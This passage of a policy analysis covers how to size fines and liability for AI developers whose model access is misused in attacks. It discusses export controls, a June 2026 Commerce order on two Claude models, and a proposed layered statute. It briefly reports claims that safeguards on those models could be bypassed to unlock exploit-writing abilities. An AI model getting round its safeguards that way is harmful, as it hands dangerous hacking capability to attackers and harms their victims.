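Companies may also turn away too many honest buyers. Suppose a customer who has passed the check still has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing $10 million of harm, for an expected harm of $100, and the company would make a $700 profit on the sale. If one case in five is penalised, a strict-liability fine of $50 million costs the company $100 on average, so it makes the sale. A fine of $500 million costs it $1,000 on average, so it refuses. Companies would probably refuse students, foreign customers and independent security researchers first, because their records are harder to check.

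Heavy penalties can also favour the largest companies. If a good screening system costs $5 million a year to run, that is $5 per customer for a company with a million customers, but $2,500 per customer for a company with 2,000, which is more than the price of the sale. Exempting small companies solves that problem but leaves out sellers who may be just as dangerous.

Ramakrishnan is most concerned that liability discourages companies from investigating risks. Evidence that managers knew of a danger can also expose a company to punitive damages. The need to prove causation can give developers an incentive to publish their models for anyone to download, which is riskier than selling access. A developer that sells access can log what customers do, while people harmed through a downloaded model have much less evidence to use in court.

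A company that expects a ruinous penalty may also take bigger risks before the judgment. It expects to go bankrupt if it does nothing, so it has a reason to rush out a more profitable and more dangerous product. Officials who propose a fine that would take nearly everything a company owns should be ready to supervise it until the case ends.

### When small and large violations cost the same

Fines that rise with the harm discourage a company already in breach from making things worse. Economists call this marginal deterrence, and flat fines remove it. A company that misses California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident and expects the full $1 million fine would pay the same whether it reports on day 20 or never.

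The same thing happens when the penalty exceeds what a company owns. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can choose between a model release with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, it would lose everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. A fault rule, as explained earlier, gives it more reason to be careful.

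### Credit for reporting

The usual answer to concealment is a lower fine for companies that report themselves. Halving the penalty, as the US sanctions and export-control agencies do, would not be enough in the $2,000 example. One harmful case in five ends in a penalty there, so a company that keeps quiet expects to pay a fifth of the full fine on average. It will report only if the discount is more than 80%.

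Such a large discount doesn't have to weaken deterrence. If a company makes 500 unscreened sales and hides the five that lead to harm, it pays one $500,000 fine on average. If it reports all five and pays $100,000 for each, it pays the same total, but the state learns about five cases instead of one and spends less on investigating them.

When the state discounts fines for companies that report themselves, it collects less from those that would have been caught anyway. A company that thinks an attack has a 60% chance of coming to light will gladly report it and pay 20% of the fine. The discount should therefore be smaller for severe attacks, and unavailable once officials or journalists know about the case.

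The discount also doesn't protect against private lawsuits. Saving $400,000 on a fine is a poor reason to publish an incident that could lead to a $10 million claim for compensation. A legislature could bar victims from using the report as evidence but let them prove their case in other ways. Some victims would then lose lawsuits they would have won with the report.

A discount for reporting also does not affect a company that never looks for incidents. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages or penalties for a developer that loses a lawsuit and had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable for that failure. Legislatures could also penalise a developer that skipped a precaution already used by a comparable company. That would spread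 good ideas quickly, but it might punish a small company for not copying an expensive measure that does little. All these penalties require a successful lawsuit, so they do not cover near misses. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would fully offset a company's reasons to avoid finding out about incidents.

### A defence for specified precautions

A legislature can instead exempt a company from the fine if it takes listed precautions. The company in the example could then sell to the customer with a one-in-100,000 risk without fearing a $500 million penalty, and a small seller would know exactly which precautions it had to take.

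The drawback is that companies will do only what the list requires. With the half-effective screening described earlier, every screened sale still carried $50,000 of expected harm, and a company with a complete defence would have no financial reason to reduce it. The list will also go out of date, and companies will lobby to keep it short. The defence should therefore cover the fine but not compensation to victims, and it should require companies to have their checks tested by an auditor, not just to publish documents as in the Illinois bill SB 3444.

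### Graded tiers

Graded tiers restore marginal deterrence by making each worse act cost more. For the $2,000 example, a statute might have four.

| What the company did | Maximum fine | What officials must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an incident late | $10,000 a day | The dates |
| Sold without screening | $10,000 per customer | The sale and the missing check |
| Sold without screening to a customer who caused severe misuse | $500,000 per case | Also the model's part in the attack |
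| Did the same knowingly, or hid it | Five times the loss | Also the loss, and what managers knew or concealed |

As calculated earlier, a $10,000 fine makes screening worthwhile if auditors penalise more than 3% of unscreened sales. The lower tiers can therefore provide most of the deterrence without requiring a victim or an estimate of the harm, and without raising a serious constitutional problem. A company that has already skipped the check still has a reason to monitor the customer, and one that has missed a deadline still has a reason to report the next day.

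Tiers make top-tier cases harder to prove and easier to bargain down. In a case with a $10 million loss, moving from the fourth tier to the third cuts the maximum fine from $50 million to $500,000. The company's lawyers would therefore fight hardest over what its managers knew, and a prosecutor short of time might accept the lower tier. A legislature could narrow the gap by adding a tier for recklessness, with a maximum perhaps equal to the loss.

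## Worked case: model access used in a severe attack

Suppose a customer pays a developer $200 a month for model access and uses it in a cyberattack that costs the victims $2 billion. Officials can fine the developer only if it broke a law, and in the United States it is hard to identify a law that it broke.

### Which law reaches the sale

Sanctions law applies if the buyer is on OFAC's list or lives in a country under broad sanctions. OFAC restricts services as well as goods, so its rules can apply whether or not model access is an export. But they don't cover a hacker who is on no list and lives in a country without broad sanctions.

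Export law could reach many more buyers, because the Commerce Department can require a licence for foreign customers in general. The department first applied export law to an AI model sold over a network in June 2026.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or transfer two of its most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Press reports said that another American company had told officials about a way to bypass the models' safeguards and unlock abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor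 and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

Selling without a licence could have brought Anthropic civil and criminal penalties under ECRA, the export-control statute. At $374,474 a violation, sales to 100,000 foreign subscribers could in theory have led to a fine of $37 billion. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody. On 26 June Commerce let some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the order on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

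### Is use over a network an export?

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the view that a company exports nothing if foreign customers use its software remotely on an American server without downloading any code. Model access closely fits that description. Cloud companies had organised their compliance around BIS's view for nearly twenty years, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

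The June letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' hacking ability gives Commerce some factual basis for using the second power, but they know of no precedent for applying it to every foreign person regardless of country. Letters of this kind usually concern particular buyers.

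Even the letter's scope is uncertain. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a policy brief from the think tank IAPS, quotes the letter's definition of a release as the "sending or taking of the model out of the United States". A customer in Canada who types a question into a website arguably takes nothing out. Anthropic evidently thought the letter covered such customers, because it shut off access to the models as well as transfers of their files. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Now that the order is gone, a court may never decide the question.

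Congress has been working on a clearer answer. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). Under the House text (U.S. Congress, *Remote Access Security Act*), Commerce could control a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if it determines the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition of remote access includes negligent access, though the bill does not make criminal convictions easier. The bill would also let Commerce bar a company from providing such access, as it can already bar one from exporting.

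The Senate version, *S. 3519* (U.S. Congress, 2025), is much narrower and has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. According to IAPS, it covers only computing infrastructure rented by buyers tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It would control the chips a Chinese company rents to train its own model, but not a subscription to another company's model. IAPS reads the House text as broad enough to cover model access.

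Neither version had become law by early December 2026. The House bill was in the Senate Banking Committee in June, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. That month its sponsor, Representative Mike Lawler, offered the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip export bills for the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The package also covers Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). That language concerns chips, so it would probably not cover a model subscription.

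Commerce's new rule, which BIS (2026) announced in November, has the same focus. It controls remote access to advanced chips and servers. The rule requires a licence to export chips if a party knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule narrows the older opinions without overturning them.

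So export law probably covers a network sale today only if Commerce has sent the seller a letter like Anthropic's, and even then a court might disagree. The sponsors of the Senate bill acknowledge that ECRA does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)). A company fighting a fine would quote them, and Commerce would answer that Congress often passes laws to confirm a power an agency already has.

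### The case

The facts of this case bring the sale within every scheme so that the schemes can be compared. A developer had revenue of $20 billion last year and spent $1 billion on the computing power to train its model. It sells one account at $200 a month for six months, for $1,200. The buyer is foreign, and Commerce had told the developer that it needed a licence to sell to foreign buyers. The developer had also promised, in its published safety framework, to check customers before giving them access to the model's hacking abilities. It did not check this buyer, who used the model in 400 sessions to prepare the attack.

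Investigators conclude that a quarter of the $2 billion loss would not have happened without the access, so the harm to attribute to the sale is $500 million. If the state penalises one such case in four, the fine that matches the harm is

$500 million ÷ 0.25 = $2 billion

The fine equals the victims' total loss only because the two quarters cancel out. If the state penalised half of cases, the fine would be $1 billion.

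| Scheme | Maximum fine | Share of the $2 billion | What officials must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the price of the sale | $2,400 | 0.0001% | An unlicensed sale to a foreign buyer, and that network access is an export |
| Export law now, one violation | $374,474 | 0.02% | The same |
| Export law now, counted by month | $2.2 million | 0.1% | Also that each month was a separate export |
| Export law now, counted by session | $150 million | 7.5% | Also that each session was a separate export |
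| Pending export bill, one violation | $1.2 million | 0.06% | The same as for one violation now, for a sale after the bill becomes law |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.05% | That the developer broke its own framework |
| 10% of training compute, as in SB 1047 | $100 million | 5% | A breach of a safety duty that caused the harm |
| 3% of revenue, as in the EU AI Act | $600 million | 30% | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act |
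| Twice the gross loss | Up to $4 billion | 200% | A federal crime and the size of the loss, beyond reasonable doubt |
| A civil fine matching the harm | $2 billion | 100% | The loss, the model's part in it, and the chance of a penalty |

The export formula replaces $2,400 with $374,474, so the price of the sale has no effect on the maximum, which depends on the number of violations. If each session counts as a violation, a buyer who did the same work in 40 long sessions instead of 400 short ones would cut the maximum from $150 million to $15 million. Raising the fixed sum to $1.2 million would increase the maximum for 400 sessions to $480 million, but the maximum would be only $1.2 million if BIS treated the subscription as a single violation.

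The revenue ceiling allows the largest penalty officials could impose without proving the loss. By coincidence, the EU's 10% antitrust ceiling comes to exactly $2 billion here.

Twice the gross loss is the only existing formula that can exceed $2 billion, but it is also the least certain. Prosecutors would have to prove a crime, such as a wilful breach of the licence requirement, and carelessness would not be enough. If the court counted only the quarter of the loss that the access caused, the maximum would fall to $1 billion. If the judge decided that working out the loss would take too long, the ordinary maximum for the crime would apply, which is $1 million for an export violation.

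If victims sue and recover the $500 million, the fine should fall to $1.5 billion.

### What would have made the developer check?

A smaller fine might have been enough if the check would have caught the buyer. Suppose checking a customer costs $300, always works, and one unchecked account in a million leads to an attack like this. The state penalises one attack in four, so the developer pays once in four million unchecked accounts. The fine that makes checking worthwhile is therefore

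$300 × 4 million = $1.2 billion

That is twice the 3% ceiling and 12 times the ceiling based on training costs. In the $2,000 example, the threshold was only $150,000 because misuse was much more common, at one sale in 100. When attacks are this rare, even the smallest of the three targets requires a very large fine if officials wait for an attack before imposing it.

Checking is still worth its cost. Each unchecked account carries $500 of expected harm (a one-in-a-million chance of a $500 million loss), and the check costs $300. But if attacks were half as common, the expected harm would be $250, and a legislature should not require the check for this risk alone.

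If the law instead punished the developer for not checking a customer, and auditors penalised one unchecked account in 20, any fine above $6,000 per account would be enough to deter skipped checks. The current maximum export penalty of $374,474 would be enough even if auditors penalised only one in 1,200. None of the current US laws in the table directly requires the developer to check customers. California can enforce such checks here only because the developer promised them in its framework.

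### A reseller and a near miss

Now suppose a reseller with $1 million in assets sold the account. Everything else about the attack is the same.

In another version, the seller is the original developer, and police arrest the buyer before the attack begins, so there is no loss. Experts estimate that the sale carried a 0.1% chance of a $500 billion loss, counting only the loss the model would have added. The expected harm is $500 million, the same as the harm attributed to the sale in the first version. With a one-in-four chance of a penalty, the fine that matches the risk is again $2 billion.

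| Scheme | Reseller, same attack | Developer, near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Export law now, one violation | $374,474, which it can pay | $374,474 |
| Export law now, counted by session | $150 million, of which it pays $1 million | $150 million |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing, because the law does not cover it | $1 million |
| 10% of training compute | Nothing, because it trained no model | $100 million if officials prove an imminent threat to the public, otherwise nothing |
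| 3% of revenue | Probably nothing, because the ceiling applies to providers of models | $600 million |
| Twice the gross loss | $4 billion, of which it pays $1 million | $1 million, the ordinary maximum |
| A fine matching the actual harm | $2 billion, of which it pays $1 million | Nothing |
| A fine matching the expected harm | $2 billion, of which it pays $1 million | $2 billion |

The reseller owes nothing under three of the schemes and cannot pay the full penalty under most of the others. It can lose at most $1 million, so its expected payment is $250,000 for each attack that does $500 million of attributable harm. Spread over four million unchecked accounts, $1 million comes to 25 cents an account, so the reseller has no financial reason to spend $300 checking each one.

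A fine for skipping checks still deters the reseller unless it has too many accounts. If auditors fine the reseller $10,000 for one in every 20 unchecked accounts, each unchecked account costs it $500 on average. By skipping checks on 500 accounts, it would save $150,000 but expect to owe $250,000, which it can pay. Above about 3,300 unchecked accounts, it would save more than the $1 million it could lose, so it would have no financial reason to check anybody.

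In the near miss, the fines that depend on actual losses drop to nothing or to the ordinary maximum. The export and California penalties stay the same, but they would also be the same if the buyer had planned only to deface a website. The Commission has to consider gravity, so it has some room under the 3% ceiling to treat a dangerous failure more severely.

Only a fine based on expected harm reflects the danger, but near misses are harder to penalise than attacks because they have no victims to report them and may leave no trace outside the company. If the state penalised only one near miss in 40, the matching fine would be $20 billion, a full year of the developer's revenue. A court is unlikely to approve that for a loss that never happened. A regulator would do better to raise the chance of a penalty through audits and lower fines for companies that report themselves. If the chance rose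 to one in two, the matching fine would be $1 billion.

### A layered design

No single scheme works in all three versions, but a legislature could combine parts of several schemes in one statute. The amounts below fit this case and would need testing against real costs.

#### A sum per unchecked customer

The statute would require sellers to check customers before giving them access to listed dangerous capabilities, and would fine sellers up to $10,000 for each customer they did not check. The fine would not depend on the price of the sale, and audits could find violations without waiting for one of the rare attacks. Counting violations by customer would also prevent the dispute over months and sessions. The duty would cover American buyers, whom even the House version of the Remote Access Security Act leaves out. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, describes that bill as requiring customer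 checks, but the House text only gives Commerce the power to write rules.

The strongest objection is that a determined attacker will pass the identity check. Somebody planning a $2 billion attack can buy a stolen identity, and the company will then have met its duty and handed over the model anyway. Checks stop careless criminals and make others easier to trace, but other parts of the statute have to address the remaining risk.

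Cost is a lesser objection if the duty to check customers covers only those who need the dangerous capabilities. At $2,400 per account per year, $20 billion of revenue would mean about 8.3 million accounts, and checking all of them at $300 each would cost $2.5 billion. If only 100,000 customers need those capabilities, checking them would cost $30 million.

#### A cap on the total for missing checks

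Counting violations by customer can produce an excessive total, as counting by query did earlier. The statute could cap the total for missing checks at the greatest of 3% of worldwide revenue, 30% of training compute cost and $15 million. The cap would be $600 million for this developer. The training-cost alternative covers a company that has built a powerful model but sold little, and the fixed sum covers the reseller. Without the fixed sum, a reseller with 500 customers paying $1,200 each would have a cap of $18,000, less than two fines.

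The best argument against the cap is that it protects the largest offenders. A developer that skipped a million checks would save $300 million, and a $600 million fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of paying was above 50%. Applying the cap to each year of a breach would help if the breach lasted several years. If it lasted a year or less, officials would have to rely on catching the breach quickly and stopping new sales until the checks worked.

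#### An addition for the harm or the risk

After an attack, the regulator would raise the total to the attributable harm divided by the chance of a penalty. After a near miss, it would use the expected harm instead. The cap would not apply to this addition, since it would otherwise limit the penalty in a $2 billion case to $600 million. A company that made every check would still owe the addition, although a careful company should pay less. This part of the statute makes companies look for precautions that no rule yet describes.

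The objection is that nobody can measure a 0.1% chance. If the true figure were 0.01%, the right fine would be $200 million instead of $2 billion, and each side would have an expert to support its figure. A statute could reduce the problem by using bands. Officials would only have to show, for example, that the expected harm was between $100 million and $1 billion, and the fine would be based on the bottom of the band. The fine for the near miss would then be $400 million, a fifth of the full amount, so it would deter less. But a judge would find it much easier to uphold, and two experts who disagreed by a factor of three might still agree on the band.

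The regulator would deduct the fines for missing checks, any compensation to victims and any penalties paid to other governments for the same harm.

#### Proof that the seller can pay

Each year a seller would have to show that it could pay a plausible fine. The developer might have to show that it could raise $2 billion from cash, credit or insurance even if its sales had just fallen sharply. The reseller would deposit a $200,000 bond, enough to cover 20 fines. The developer would owe whatever the reseller could not pay, unless the developer had tested the reseller's checks. Without these rules, the other fines would do little to deter sellers that could not pay them.

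Requiring every seller to show that it could pay $2 billion would also push small sellers out of the market, including some that do no harm. A start-up with $20 million could not meet that requirement, and only a handful of companies would be left selling model access. The amount a seller must be able to pay should therefore depend on the capabilities it sells. A start-up whose model cannot help with a serious attack would need only the bond, while one whose model can would need a larger backer. This would still exclude some companies, which is probably right for the most dangerous capabilities.

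#### Power to suspend access

A regulator should be able to order a seller to cut off a customer, stop taking new ones or withdraw a dangerous capability. An order stops an attack in progress, which no fine can do, and works on a seller with no assets. It can also cost a large company more than a fine. The June order lasted 18 days, and losing all sales for that long would cost this developer about $1 billion in revenue.

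The strongest objection comes from the June order, which cut off paying customers around the world who had done nothing wrong. Commerce did not publish the order or its reasons, and Just Security reports speculation that officials were singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. A company that fears an arbitrary shutdown may spend its effort on pleasing officials instead of on safety. The statute should require an end date, a court hearing within days, and published reasons with secret details removed.

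Suspension would also do less damage if companies knew who their customers were. Companies that had already checked customers for dangerous capabilities could cut off a narrower group than Anthropic did.

### The three versions under the design

The last table shows how the design applies to each version, assuming that investigators find 20,000 unchecked customers at the developer and 500 at the reseller, and that nobody has yet paid compensation.

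| | Developer, attack | Reseller, attack | Developer, near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for missing checks | $200 million | $5 million | $200 million |
| Addition for the harm or the risk | $1.8 billion | $1.995 billion | $200 million |
| Total | $2 billion | $2 billion | $400 million |
| Who pays | Developer | Reseller, up to about $1 million; developer owes the rest if it never tested the reseller's checks | Developer |

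The reseller's case is still the weakest. If the developer tested the checks and the attacker passed them with a stolen identity, the state collects about $1 million of the $2 billion. A legislature could make the developer pay the addition for harm whether or not it had tested the checks. The developer would then supply fewer resellers and charge them more, so some honest buyers would lose cheap access.
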